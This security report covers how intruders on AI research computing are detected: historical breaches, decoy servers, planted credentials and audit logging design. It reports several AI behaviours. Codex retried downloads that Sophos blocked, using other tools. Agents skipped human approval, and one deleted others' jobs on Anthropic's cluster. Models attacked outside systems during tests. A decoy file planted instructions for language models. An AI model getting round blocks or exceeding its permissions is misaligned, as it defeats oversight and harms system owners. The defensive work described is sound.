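Some actions by AI agents match rules that vendors wrote to detect intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports on one week of alerts in June from customers' Windows machines. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the agent actions that Sophos blocked involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running programs. In one case, Codex tried to install Python from the official website using a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. One second later, Codex tried again with a different output path. After ten minutes and several more attempts, it switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked.

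Analysts used to regard this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker, since a simple script would have stopped at the first failure. Sophos now considers it routine for harmless agents. The equivalent on a GPU machine might be an agent that tries to download a file with curl, then wget, then a few lines of Python. The figures show which rules agents trigger, but not what share of agents trigger any, and they do not cover Linux.

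Exempting everything that a known agent starts would be a mistake, because the same actions can come from a harmless agent, an agent that an attacker runs, or a researcher's agent that has followed malicious instructions hidden in its input (The Hacker News, 2026). In the third case, the account, machine and parent program are all the expected ones. Attackers also use the same products as researchers. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code.

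Even good records can leave it unclear whether activity is ordinary work or an attack. In a case Elastic investigated in July 2026, shells under Claude Code on a developer's Mac logged in to a web page through a free tunnel service and retrieved spending figures. They then opened a second tunnel, which made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background services to keep the connection alive after a restart. Elastic concluded that the developer might have been managing a private dashboard with the agent's help, or the activity might have been something more serious.

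Elastic recommends that analysts keep alerts on outcomes, such as a tunnel or a new background service, whichever program started them. Routine commands run by an agent can be logged without an alert. Sophos similarly adjusted a five-year-old rule about command formatting because agents now write commands in that style, but it would keep blocking programs that decrypt browser passwords. On a Linux research machine, the equivalent rules to keep are those that protect private keys, tokens and weight files. An agent that needs one of these can have its own credential with narrow permissions, and then any attempt to read the researcher's key deserves an alert.

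Both companies also found agents running with a setting that skips requests for human approval. A security team can record that setting when the agent starts. Developers often use it to save time, so it doesn't indicate an attack. But when it is on, the researcher may not have seen the command that raised the alert, so her failure to recognise it doesn't prove that an intruder typed it.

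## How have intruders on research systems been discovered?

In the best-documented cases on research systems, defenders first noticed a side effect, such as a strange error message or a sudden loss of computing jobs. Other cases are known because security companies set up decoy machines to attract attacks and record everything the attackers did.

| Case | Way in | Time unnoticed | What revealed it |
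|---|---|---|---|
| kernel.org, found in 2011 | Possibly a stolen user credential | 17 days by the first count, up to two years by a later one | An error message about a program the server didn't have |
| European supercomputers, 2020 | Stolen SSH credentials | Unclear for most centres | Unclear, probably warnings between centres in some cases |
| Exposed Jupyter servers, about 2022 | No password | None on the decoys | Decoys |
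| Marimo notebooks, 2026 | A flaw that gave a shell without a login | None on the decoys | Decoys |
| Anthropic's research cluster, 2026 | No intruder, only an employee's AI agents | Unclear | One agent deleted many jobs |

### Kernel.org's two intruders

Kernel.org distributes the source code of the Linux kernel. In August 2011, its administrators discovered that somebody had root access to the main server, hera. Their email to developers, reproduced by the SANS Internet Storm Center, dates the break-in to 12 August at the latest. According to The Hacker News' *Kernel.org Server Rooted and 448 users credentials compromised* (2011), the break-in went undetected for another 17 days, and the intruder may have entered with a user's stolen credential. The administrators did not know how the intruder then gained root access.

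The intruder had modified SSH files around 19 August and added a start-up file, but neither change led to the discovery. The first sign was an error message about Xnest, a graphical desktop program that wasn't on the server, trying to use the device file that gives direct access to memory. The Register (2011) reports that the malware was Phalanx, a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) that was already in circulation. The administrators were partly lucky, because an attacker would normally choose something more tailored and less likely to be detected for such a valuable target, according to a security researcher who spoke to The Register.

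The server also held logs of user interactions and some exploit code, which the administrators kept. Comparing the SSH files with known good copies every night could have revealed the change about nine days earlier. The comparison should run from another machine, because an intruder with root can alter the checking tool.

The Linux Foundation's *The cracking of kernel.org* reassured users that nobody could have secretly changed the kernel's source code. The version-control system, git, calculates a number from the contents of every file and from the whole history. Thousands of developers have their own copies of the code, so git would have detected a mismatch the next time they updated. An AI developer can use the same kind of number to check whether anyone has altered a weight file, but not whether anyone has copied it, because copying doesn't change the number.

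The 17-day figure turned out to be too low. *Ebury is alive but unseen* (Léveillé, 2024), a study for the security company ESET, confirmed that other malware, Ebury, had compromised kernel.org from 2009 to 2011. Ebury alters the SSH client and server to steal credentials. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) reports that four servers were infected, two of them possibly for as long as two years, about 43 times the original estimate. The attackers obtained the password hashes (scrambled passwords) of 551 accounts and recovered about half of the passwords, according to *Linux maintainers were infected for 2 years by SSH-dwelling backdoor*.

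According to Linux Adictos' *Ebury has been active since 2009*, the discrepancy arose because the 17 days were counted from when a different group installed Phalanx. The administrators seem to have found the more conspicuous intruder and dated the break-in from that installation.

ESET's evidence came largely from sources other than the victims' own monitoring. Dutch police contacted the company in late 2021 about servers they suspected were infected with Ebury. Police forces later seized servers that contained the attackers' tools, records of their activity and a long list of victims. Léveillé also used decoys and information from victims. The group installed Ebury on nearly 400,000 servers over almost 15 years, and more than 100,000 were still compromised in late 2023.

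Ebury also alters SSH terminal sessions, so an administrator who looks for it over SSH may see a false list of files or processes. Defenders can avoid this by copying the server's disk and examining the copy on a clean machine.

### Stolen SSH keys at European supercomputers

On 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh closed access to its ARCHER supercomputer after someone exploited its login nodes. Supercomputing centres in Germany and Switzerland also shut out their users that week. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers were moving from one victim to the next with stolen SSH credentials and mining cryptocurrency, in at least one case only at night.

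Researchers often have accounts at several centres and connect to one from another, so the attackers' logins between centres could pass for normal work. The centres' public notices said little about when the attackers had entered or how they were first detected. Since the closures came so close together, some centres probably started looking for intruders only after another centre warned them.

Comparing login records across centres might have revealed the attackers sooner. An account that logs in to three centres in one night may look normal in each centre's log, but the combination is unusual. An AI developer that rents clusters from several cloud providers has the same problem on a smaller scale, and can solve it by sending all login records to one store. Night-time mining should also stand out if compute nodes are busy while the scheduler lists no jobs.

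### Decoy Jupyter servers

Aqua Security's *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools*, from about 2022, describes attacks on the company's internet-connected decoy Jupyter servers. Most attackers entered through misconfigured servers, and most of them then started a cryptocurrency miner. Many first created a user or added an SSH key so they could return. One attacker opened a notebook by hand and pasted in a Python program that encrypted the server's files for ransom. Others installed backdoors or tried to obtain root. A botnet run by the group TeamTNT mined cryptocurrency and collected credentials and access keys.

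The decoys recorded these attacks from the start, so they can't be used to measure how long an attack goes unnoticed. But Aqua Security also searched for real servers and found more than 70 internet-exposed JupyterLab installations. Most required no login and already had malware on them. Their owners either hadn't noticed or hadn't acted, although an outsider could find the infection with a search engine and a browser. Any organisation can run the same search on its own network addresses every week.

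Research machines run long, processor-intensive Python jobs every day. Aqua Security recommends looking for such processes because they are normally unusual, but on a research machine an alert for them would mostly flag training jobs. A new SSH key is better evidence of an intruder, because researchers add keys rarely enough that the security team can ask about each one.

### The eight-second attack on Marimo

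Marimo is an open-source Python notebook, less widely used than Jupyter. On 8 April 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Marimo server open a terminal on it without logging in. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The attacker connected briefly to confirm that the flaw worked, came back to look around, and then read a configuration file containing cloud credentials. This last visit took less than three minutes.

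*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack in May in which the attacker used an AI agent for much of the work. The attacker took two cloud credentials from a Marimo server and used them to retrieve an SSH key from the victim's secret store, a cloud service that holds passwords and keys. The key opened an SSH gateway, a machine through which users reach an internal network, and the agent copied an internal database from there. Clark puts the attack at under an hour, but the published timeline adds up to about 69 minutes. The twelve requests for the SSH key came from eleven network addresses within 22 seconds. A rule that counts requests per address would have missed this pattern, but counting them per credential would have found all twelve.

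A third attacker followed the same route and became known for speed. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that the attacker connected to the notebook at 18:57:22, used a stored cloud credential four seconds later, and logged in to the SSH gateway at 18:57:30. Mascellino's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026) reports that the attacker was a person who showed no sign of using a language model.

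The target was almost certainly a decoy, although neither article calls it one. Sysdig had planted a file in the vulnerable container with instructions for any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had profiled on this flaw repeated the marker, but this one inspected the file twice and never did. A company is unlikely to leave such a file on a vulnerable production server and let an intruder run more than 850 commands. Sysdig also says that its Marimo servers in April were decoys with realistic fake credentials. Clark does not say whether the May target was also a decoy, but the complete recording of the agent's commands suggests that it was.

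Sysdig was recording the nine-hour session, so the attacker did not go unnoticed. The eight seconds cover only the final run, when one command executed eight scripts. They exclude the search for a route, in which the attacker spent about four hours writing and testing those scripts on the server. On a real network, the search might have taken longer, because nobody would have left credentials there for an attacker to find.

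An analyst can't respond within eight seconds, but the first connection came at 12:52, about six hours before the fast run. A sensor on the machine would probably have recorded the new scripts, though eight new Python files are not unusual on a research machine. A terminal session without a login is unusual if the notebook requires users to log in. Defenders can check the shells that a notebook server starts against the server's login records, and raise an alert when a shell has no matching user.

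Defenders can also detect intruders later in the attack, when they try to read the gateway's key. Mascellino reports that Sysdig advises limiting the notebook's cloud permissions so that it can't read the key. The attempt would then fail, and the cloud provider's log can record the refusal. This works against both human attackers and AI agents, because both need the key.

Some Marimo attacks would be harder to recognise on a research machine. Sysdig (2026) describes one, three days after the disclosure, that used malware hosted on Hugging Face, where researchers download models every day. A rule that flags downloads from unfamiliar addresses would not have detected it.

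### Planting decoys inside the network

Defenders can also put decoys among real machines. The simplest is a fake credential, such as a cloud key that has no permissions and that no program needs. If someone uses it, they have probably been reading files they had no reason to open.

Attackers often try planted keys quickly. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a Stony Brook University study that used 300 decoy container images, in which someone abused a planted key 7.86 seconds after its image went online. An intruder who finds a key in a home directory may wait longer, as the attacker in May did before using the stolen cloud credentials. Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, and saw an attacker steal its credentials and try to misuse its agent.

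A planted cloud key is particularly useful on a machine without a working sensor, because the cloud provider records any attempt to use it. The key should go in a file that an intruder would search but a researcher's own tools would not load, or it will cause false alerts. AI coding agents may cause some anyway, since they sometimes look for credentials when a command fails. An intruder who copies a weight file without trying the planted key will not trigger the alert. A decoy weight file next to the real ones might catch that person if the file server logs who opens it.

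### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July, describes one incident that involved no intruder, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that acted without asking permission, and Anthropic did not monitor those either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs.

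The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic found out about agents that were skipping permission checks when one of them deleted jobs that weren't its own. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It also believes that controls it has since introduced would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

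The same agents could have read every file they had access to unnoticed, and so could an intruder using the employee's account. Comparing the agent programs running on the cluster with those that send records to the monitoring system would probably have revealed these agents before the deletion. The scheduler could also block ordinary accounts from deleting other people's jobs and raise an alert on any attempt.

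In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on such clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had expanded monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

In another set of incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real outside systems during security tests, but nobody had searched the test records. The earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may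 be too strong, but the timing shows that an outside event prompted the review.

### How long other organisations take

*M-Trends 2025* covers investigations in 2024 by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The median intruder went unnoticed for 11 days. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation, sometimes the attackers.

| How the victim found out | Median time unnoticed |
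|---|---|
| The attacker announced it, usually with a ransom demand | 5 days |
| The organisation found it | 10 days |
| Another outside party reported it | 26 days |

The original 17-day estimate for kernel.org would be fairly ordinary among these cases, as would the three weeks in CISA's federal agency case, but Ebury's two years on kernel.org would be unusually long. There are too few research cases to tell whether research systems generally do better or worse than others. Outsiders did play a similar part in the research cases, though. Police and ESET established how long Ebury had been on kernel.org, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its transcripts.

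A median of 11 days is also very slow compared with the Marimo attacks. The attacker in May copied the database 69 minutes after first connecting, and 11 days is about 230 times as long. Quick detection would still limit what an intruder does next, but it would often come too late to prevent the first theft.

### Intrusions that never enter the record

Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody discovered. For example, an intruder who copied a training method in 2023 and was never found would not appear in its figures. Leaving out such cases makes intrusions look shorter and easier to detect than they are.

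Suppose that in one year 50 intruders mine cryptocurrency on research machines and another 50 quietly copy files. Defenders discover 80% of the miners, because machines slow down and electricity bills rise, but only 10% of the thieves. The record then contains

50 × 0.80 = 40 miners and 50 × 0.10 = 5 thieves.

Theft makes up 5 of the 45 known cases (11%) but half of all intrusions. The two discovery rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones, so theft's true share could be slightly or much higher than its share of known cases.

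A thief may leave little behind. According to Sysdig, the first Marimo attacker installed no miner, downloaded no tools and did not try to secure a way back. On an ordinary research server, the only traces might have been a few web connections and a short-lived shell, plus a record of the file access if someone had written a rule for it. Mining can also be hard to notice, as SANSAR's false GPU readings showed.

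Decoys reduce this bias because they record quiet attackers as completely as noisy ones. Most attacks on Aqua Security's decoys still ended in mining, so mining was common on exposed notebooks, at least around 2022, and not just easier to notice. But decoys on the internet are biased too, because they attract people who scan for any vulnerable server. Someone who wants a particular developer's weights is more likely to steal an employee's password, which the decoys wouldn't record.

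*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) links nine incidents at AI developer platforms, disclosed in October 2026, to attackers who use AI agents, and describes such attacks as noisy. Companies found these incidents and chose to disclose them, so quieter attacks on the same platforms could have gone undetected or undisclosed.

A developer can get a less biased picture by searching its records when nothing seems wrong. Anthropic's July review found incidents that had caused no alarm at the time, but Anthropic carried it out only because of the news from OpenAI. A security team could instead pick one research machine and one past week at random each month, and try to account for every login, every outgoing transfer above a gigabyte and every read of a weight file. Most months it will probably find only missing logs, which are also worth knowing about.

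## Which records distinguish an intruder from a researcher?

To account for a large outgoing transfer, an analyst has to establish who did what to which data, from where, with which credential, and where the data went. No single log on a shared hub contains all of this, so the logs need enough fields in common for the analyst to join them.

| Part of the question | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Who? | Verified user, login session |
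| Did what? | Notebook and kernel identifiers, process, parent process, container |
| From where? | Address and device of the login |
| With which credential? | Identifier of the key or token, but not its value |
| To which data? | File path or dataset label |
| Where did it go? | Destination address and account, bytes sent |

Every record also needs an accurate time.

A username in a record doesn't prove who used the account. OSV's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026) describes a flaw in Jupyter Server, the program that each notebook server runs. Login cookies stayed valid after a user changed her password, so an intruder with an old cookie could have kept working under her name. Version 2.18.0 fixed this. JupyterHub normally handles logins itself, so the flaw probably matters most for servers that researchers start on their own workstations. Besides the username, a good login record includes how and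 when the user last authenticated, and on which device.

Programs often act for people, so some records need to identify both the program and the person. *TRAIL*, by Rosenberg, Cardone and colleagues, describes a system at the Texas Advanced Computing Center that combines logs from two JupyterHubs and ten science gateways, which are websites for using supercomputers. Each record of a file operation includes the account that made the request and the account on whose behalf it acted. An AI developer could log coding agents the same way, with the agent as the account making the request and the researcher as the account it acts for.

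File paths can also be misleading because the same network drive may appear as /data on one machine and /mounted-data on another. A search for one path would miss activity recorded under the other. TRAIL keeps a list of equivalent paths and converts each one to a single standard form.

TRAIL uses tracking identifiers to join its records. Suppose a user's session on a gateway has the identifier portal.123. When she submits a job, the job receives its own identifier, job.456, and stores portal.123 as its parent. Every file operation by the job then carries job.456. An analyst can start from a file and follow the identifiers back to a session, or start from a suspicious session and list the files its jobs copied.

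TRAIL's coverage reflects its main purpose, which is to help scientists reproduce results. It records operations that pass through the centre's own interface, such as copying, uploading and deleting, but its list of operations does not include reading. A notebook cell that opened a file with ordinary Python would leave no entry.

### What each source supplies

| Source | Fields it supplies | Main fields it lacks | Who could alter it |
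|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and proxy logs | User, login address, server start | Code, files, destinations | Whoever controls the hub |
| Jupyter Server events | Kernel identifier, files handled through the browser | User, code, files that code opens | Often the user |
| Auditing inside the notebook kernel | Code, connections, new programs | Verified user | The user, whose code runs in the same process |
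| Linux audit records | Process, parent, account, file path, destination | Notebook, bytes sent | Root on the host |
| Network flows | Addresses, times, bytes sent | User, process, file | Whoever controls the network equipment |
| Storage and cloud access logs | Credential, file or dataset, action | Process, notebook, uploads to other customers' accounts | Whoever administers the storage |

JupyterHub's structured events have three documented fields: the action (start or stop), the username and the server's name. An older version of the JupyterHub documentation warns that the record is often incomplete, because a server that stops when its machine fails produces no event. An analyst who relied on these events might think a session was still open hours after it ended.

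Jupyter Server has a separate event system. *Make kernel_id as a conditional optional field*, a proposed code change, includes the full definition of the kernel event. The event contains the action, the kernel's identifier and name, and whether the action succeeded. The definition marks the event as personal data but has no field for the user. According to Jupyter's source code, file events contain the path and an action such as "copy" or "delete", but they don't identify the user either. On JupyterHub, each server normally belongs to one person, so the program that collects the events can add that person's name and session identifier.

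A Linux audit record links a process to a destination, and a network flow record gives the number of bytes transferred. If a notebook kernel read the dataset from cloud storage, neither record contains the dataset's name, so the storage log is also needed.

### Recording inside an encrypted session

Supercomputing centres lost the ability to monitor their users' activity once before, when SSH replaced login programs that sent everything unencrypted. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California responded with a modified SSH server that let its intrusion detection system analyse what users typed while the connection stayed encrypted (NERSC, 2008).

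Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* describes an SSH server that records data after decrypting it and sends each event, such as a login, a line of typing or the opening of a tunnel, to a separate analysis machine. All events from one SSH session share an identifier. Rules on the analysis machine, rather than the server, determine which events are suspicious, so NERSC's staff can write a rule for a new attack and also apply it to old logs. This isn't possible with sensors that discard events before storage.

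By default, the server keeps up to 15 lines or 64 kilobytes of output after each line a user types, because the rest of the output from a long compilation has almost no value as evidence. In a test with 13 commands, recording added about 0.6% to the running time.

By 2011 the system had run for nearly three years on about 350 hosts, with an average of 52,000 logins a day, and had helped NERSC identify roughly three dozen stolen accounts. Campbell admits that this is closer to an anecdote than a test, since there was no control group. The number of stolen accounts the system missed is unknown.

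In one case, an intruder logged in with a password that the account's owner had reused at another site. They started a shell without a terminal, turned off the command history, created a folder named "...", and downloaded and compiled an exploit, which failed. Downloading and compiling look ordinary on a research machine, but few researchers would choose that folder name. The shell without a terminal was a useful sign at the time, but code editors such as Visual Studio Code now connect over SSH in a similar way, so a rule for it would probably flag many researchers.

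According to NERSC's notice to users, the modified SSH runs on all its systems, with Zeek as the analyser. *iSSH v. Auditd* compared the modified SSH with the Linux audit system and also considered the SSH keystroke records useful for tracking malicious users. But these records don't include notebook cells, which arrive through a browser rather than SSH. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* suggests designing an equivalent inside the notebook kernel, using instrumented SSH as a guide.

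### Auditing notebook code

Code is easiest to record in the browser. The plugin in *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* works there and needs no attention once the user has activated it. It would not record code that reached the server from another program, such as an AI agent. That gap is acceptable in a study of volunteers, but a security team needs a record from the server side.

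*A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) presents DataInquirer, a tool that writes each cell to disk before the kernel runs it, so the code survives even if it crashes the kernel. DataInquirer does not record variables. If a cell contained only "upload(data)", the log would not show what "data" held, and the analyst would still need the storage log.

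Kernels also normally broadcast each cell they receive. In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*, Hussein (2017) asked how to record everything, and Thomas Kluyver suggested connecting a second client to listen to these broadcasts. This requires little new software, but it relies on broadcasts from the same kernel that runs the user's code.

Audit hooks record what a program does rather than its code. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed them for Python, which has included them since version 3.8. When Python connects to another computer, it sends an event to any hook an administrator has installed. Stackless Python's *Audit events table* lists this event as `socket.connect` and the start of another program as `subprocess.Popen`. A hook can add the notebook kernel's identifier to each event, which makes it easier to match the host's records to a notebook.

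Python's audit hooks capture only activity that goes through Python. A compiled library can open a file or connection without raising a Python event, and code in the same process may interfere with the hook. Defenders can compare the hook's events with the host sensor's and investigate connections that only the sensor recorded. Python's guidance for defenders recommends recording every attempt to bypass auditing, most network access, and any use of debugging tools.

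### What organisations use now

Some commercial products can log the code that users run. In Databricks, a data analysis platform, an administrator can switch on "verbose audit logs". Databricks then records each cell's notebook identifier, command identifier, status, execution time and full code. It also records when the feature is switched on or off, so a security team can raise an alert if someone disables it.

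Administrators of ordinary JupyterHubs have fewer options. In *Audit user activity*, a 2023 forum thread, an administrator reported that the security team couldn't see which commands users ran. Participants in another thread, *Implementing Audit Logging*, found no ready-made way to log code, and one couldn't get the Linux audit system to work properly inside a Docker container. Running the audit system on the host avoids that problem.

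Many operators monitor resource use instead. 2i2c's *Security foundations* describes dashboards that show unusual memory use, processor load, network requests and costs, plus a tool that automatically stops cryptocurrency miners. These measures help against miners but would not show who read a particular weight file. Process names are also unreliable. An operator reports in *Best practices for monitoring a JupyterHub* that people who abuse a hub soon rename their programs "python".

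AI agents have prompted some newer tools. Datalayer documents audit records for a server that lets agents run code in notebooks. Whoever uses the server can assign each call an identifier to match the record of its start with the record of its result.

### Two sessions that each send 40 gigabytes

Suppose an AI developer's hub creates an identifier whenever it starts a user's server. It attaches the identifier to the user's container as a label and issues a temporary cloud credential that carries the same identifier. JupyterHub doesn't do this by default, but administrators can add it to the spawner. One day, the central log store receives the following simplified records from an account belonging to Ana:

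```
21:04:10 login    session=s71 user=ana method=passkey device=laptop-31
21:04:18 spawner  session=s71 container=c5e1 address=10.0.4.17
21:05:02 server   container=c5e1 notebook=eval.ipynb kernel=k8a2
21:07:33 host     container=c5e1 process=pip parent=shell to=new-site-1
21:09:46 host     container=c5e1 process=python kernel=k8a2 open=ana/cloud-credentials
21:10:05 data     session=s71 read=eval-runs label=project-a
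21:15:40 flow     from=10.0.4.17 to=cloud-storage sent=40GB
21:15:41 cloud    session=s71 account=company wrote=40GB
```

Earlier that day, it received these from Ben's account:

```
14:20:31 login    session=s72 user=ben method=old-cookie device=unknown
14:20:39 spawner  session=s72 container=c9d4 address=10.0.4.23
14:21:15 server   container=c9d4 notebook=test.ipynb kernel=k3f7
14:23:02 host     container=c9d4 process=pip parent=shell to=new-site-2
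14:24:50 host     container=c9d4 process=python kernel=k3f7 open=ben/cloud-credentials
14:25:58 data     session=s72 read=model-weights label=restricted
14:31:20 flow     from=10.0.4.23 to=cloud-storage sent=40GB
```

An analyst investigating the upload from Ben's account starts with the flow record, which identifies the sender only by a network address. The spawner's record links that address to container c9d4 and session s72. A search for s72 returns the login and the dataset, and a search for c9d4 returns the notebook, the package installation and the credentials file. The analyst then searches the company's cloud log for the data's arrival and finds 40 gigabytes written under s71 and nothing under s72.

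| Field | Ana's account | Ben's account | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Evening | Afternoon | No, it points to the wrong person |
| Process and parent | pip from a shell, then python | The same | No |
| Package source | A new site | Another new site | No |
| Credentials file | Her own | His own | No |
| Destination address | The cloud provider | The same | No |
| Bytes sent | 40 GB | 40 GB | No |
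| Login | Passkey, known laptop | Old cookie, unknown device | Partly |
| Dataset label | Her project's results | Restricted weights | Partly |
| Receiving account | The company's | Not found in the company's log | Yes, most clearly |

Each of the last three differences could be innocent. Ben may have a new laptop, he may work on the restricted weights, and the company may have asked him to send them to a partner. A single business trip to that partner with a borrowed laptop might explain all three. The analyst should therefore phone Ben rather than message his work account, which an intruder may be reading. If the transfer is still running, the analyst can suspend the session first.

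The comparison is harder if some fields are missing. If the intruder had used Ben's own laptop, the login would have looked normal, and only the dataset and the receiving account would have stood out. If all notebooks had shared one cloud credential and both uploads had happened at the same time, the cloud log would have shown a single 40-gigabyte upload with no sign of whose it was. *Our journey to JupyterHub and beyond* (Silberman, 2019) describes a similar arrangement at the security company Expel, where the hub gave every notebook the same keys for outside services so that employees didn't have to create their own.

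The example is invented, and it's hard to say how often these fields would separate real sessions, because public records of intruders and researchers on the same system are scarce. USC Information Sciences Institute's *discern* describes a project that aims to produce such records by running controlled attacks on a research testbed alongside its users' legitimate work. The sensors collect system logs, network and operating system metadata, and user interface activity. A team with this data could remove one field at a time and measure how many attacks it can still recognise.

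### Why decoy credentials rarely raise an alert

The analyst needed records from seven sources to understand what had happened in Ben's session. A single record of someone using a decoy credential can reveal an intruder, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Suppose 100 researchers each run programs that read real credentials 50 times a day. An intruder's read would look like the 5,000 legitimate ones. If each home directory also contains a decoy cloud key, the expected number of legitimate uses of the decoys is zero, however irregularly the researchers work, so the team doesn't need a baseline for each person.

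The alert should fire when someone uses the key, not when someone opens the file. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file in a home directory, and a researcher may search all her files for a word. None of them would normally present the key to the cloud provider. The team can still log which processes open the file, and after an alert use that log to identify the one that probably took the key.

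Each directory should have a different decoy, so that the key's identifier shows where the intruder found it. This would have helped in CISA's 2024 test, where the red team collected SSH keys from many users' directories. SSH keys can serve as decoys too. Campbell describes a server at NERSC that compares the keys used at login with a list of known stolen keys. A team could add its decoys to such a list and be alerted when someone tries one on any of its machines.

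Because a false alert is so unlikely, the team can let the system respond automatically. Suppose Ben's directory had contained a decoy and the intruder had tried it at 14:25:20. The upload began at 14:26:00 at one gigabit per second, or 0.125 gigabytes per second. If the hub had suspended the session one minute after the decoy's use, the upload would have run for 20 seconds and sent

20 × 0.125 = 2.5 gigabytes

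instead of 40.

Besides coding agents, harmless causes of alerts include programs that search code for leaked keys and test whether the keys work, so a team should exclude its decoys from its own scans. Colleagues may also find decoys on hubs where users can read each other's home directories, as users could at Expel.

### How much data the records produce

Suppose 100 researchers each use notebooks for four hours a day and run 92 cells an hour, the average rate in the study of students and professionals. The 600 bytes for an audit record comes from the earlier estimate, and the other numbers in the table are assumptions.

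| Records | Number per day | Size of each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook cells, with code | 36,800 | 2 KB | 74 MB |
| Reads of sensitive files | 5,000 | 600 bytes | 3 MB |
| Network connections | 500,000 | 200 bytes | 100 MB |
| All opened files | 20 million | 600 bytes | 12 GB |

The first three rows add up to 177 megabytes a day, or about 65 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Recording every opened file would add about 4.4 terabytes a year. TRAIL's figures are similar to the smaller total. Rosenberg and colleagues expected about 50,000 records and 60 megabytes a day, with the database growing by 25 gigabytes a year.

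Cell output can take more space than code. If every cell produced 64 kilobytes of output, NERSC's default limit, that would add 2.4 gigabytes a day. Coding agents would also add to the total. If each researcher kept three agents busy for eight hours, at the earlier example's rate of 450 calls an hour, they would make 360,000 calls a day. At 2 kilobytes each, that is 720 megabytes, almost ten times as much as the notebook code.

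Storage is therefore a minor problem if the team limits which file reads it records, but reading the alerts is a bigger one. The slides for *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* report 100,000 notices a day from host logs at NCSA, far more than people can read.

### Secrets and privacy

Researchers sometimes paste passwords and tokens into notebook cells, and a code log copies them to a second place. Databricks describes how a security team can automatically scan logged notebook code for mishandled credentials. The team can then revoke an exposed key and show the researcher a safer method. Jupyter Server's *Configuring Logging* warns that ordinary server logs can also contain security tokens.

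Removing secrets before storage helps, but some will remain. NERSC tells its users that it tries to filter out passwords but can't guarantee that it will catch them all. Campbell's design has a separate setting for passwords entered at login. Each site chooses whether to record them when compiling the software, and nobody can change that setting without recompiling. These passwords could help a criminal investigation, but they would also make the log very valuable to a thief. An AI developer has little reason to keep them, since a credential's identifier is enough to join the records.

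The code may be the more sensitive record, because a log of every cell would gather all of a developer's training methods in one place. An intruder who reached the log store might learn more there than on any researcher's workstation. The fields that distinguished Ana's session from Ben's did not include code. A developer could therefore keep the joined fields for a year or more and the code only briefly, in case investigators need it after an alert to reconstruct what an intruder did.

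*NCSA Security Monitoring Policy* (Slagell, 2008) similarly has NCSA discard detailed SSH logs after about four weeks unless something suspicious has happened, while login and network flow records may be kept longer. Four weeks would cover the 11-day median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, but not an intrusion as long as Ebury's on kernel.org.

Researchers may object that their employer can read every experiment and mistake. Some organisations address this in their terms of use. ICER, the research computing institute at Michigan State University, states that anyone who uses its cluster consents to monitoring and recording. NERSC went further when it introduced its SSH server by including a representative of each major group at the centre in the design and code review, and by announcing the change at user meetings and by email. It also warns users that it records sessions they open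 from its systems to other institutions.

Staff can easily find new uses for logs. Campbell reports that NERSC's staff also used old keystroke logs to solve users' technical problems. Users probably welcomed the help, but the same records could show who works slowly. A developer can reduce this concern by requiring a second person's approval before anyone reads logged code, and by recording the analysts' searches. It should also publish a rule against using the logs to assess performance.

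### Keeping root from changing the records

Copying logs to a central store protects them from an intruder with root only if it happens quickly. In the example, the session in Ben's account took less than 11 minutes from login to the end of the upload. Hourly copying could have left all the host's records open to changes. DataInquirer's immediate writes to disk protect against a crash, but not against an intruder with root on the same machine.

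NERSC's server sends each event to the analysis machine as it occurs, over an encrypted connection. If that machine fails, users can keep working, but the security data is lost. A research group will probably make the same choice, because few people would accept a hub that stopped whenever its log store did. An analyst might then mistake the missing records for a period of inactivity. Datalayer's server also lets a call go ahead when it can't save an audit record, but it reports an error each time. Numbering the events would help too, since the log store could raise an alert when a number is missing.

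The machine that sends the records should have permission to add them to the store but not to change or delete them. However, Databricks' *Audit log reference* strongly discourages moving audit logs off the platform, because they may expose sensitive data. That advice makes sense for logs that contain full code, but a developer could leave the code on the platform and send only the identifiers, labels, destinations and byte counts to its own store.

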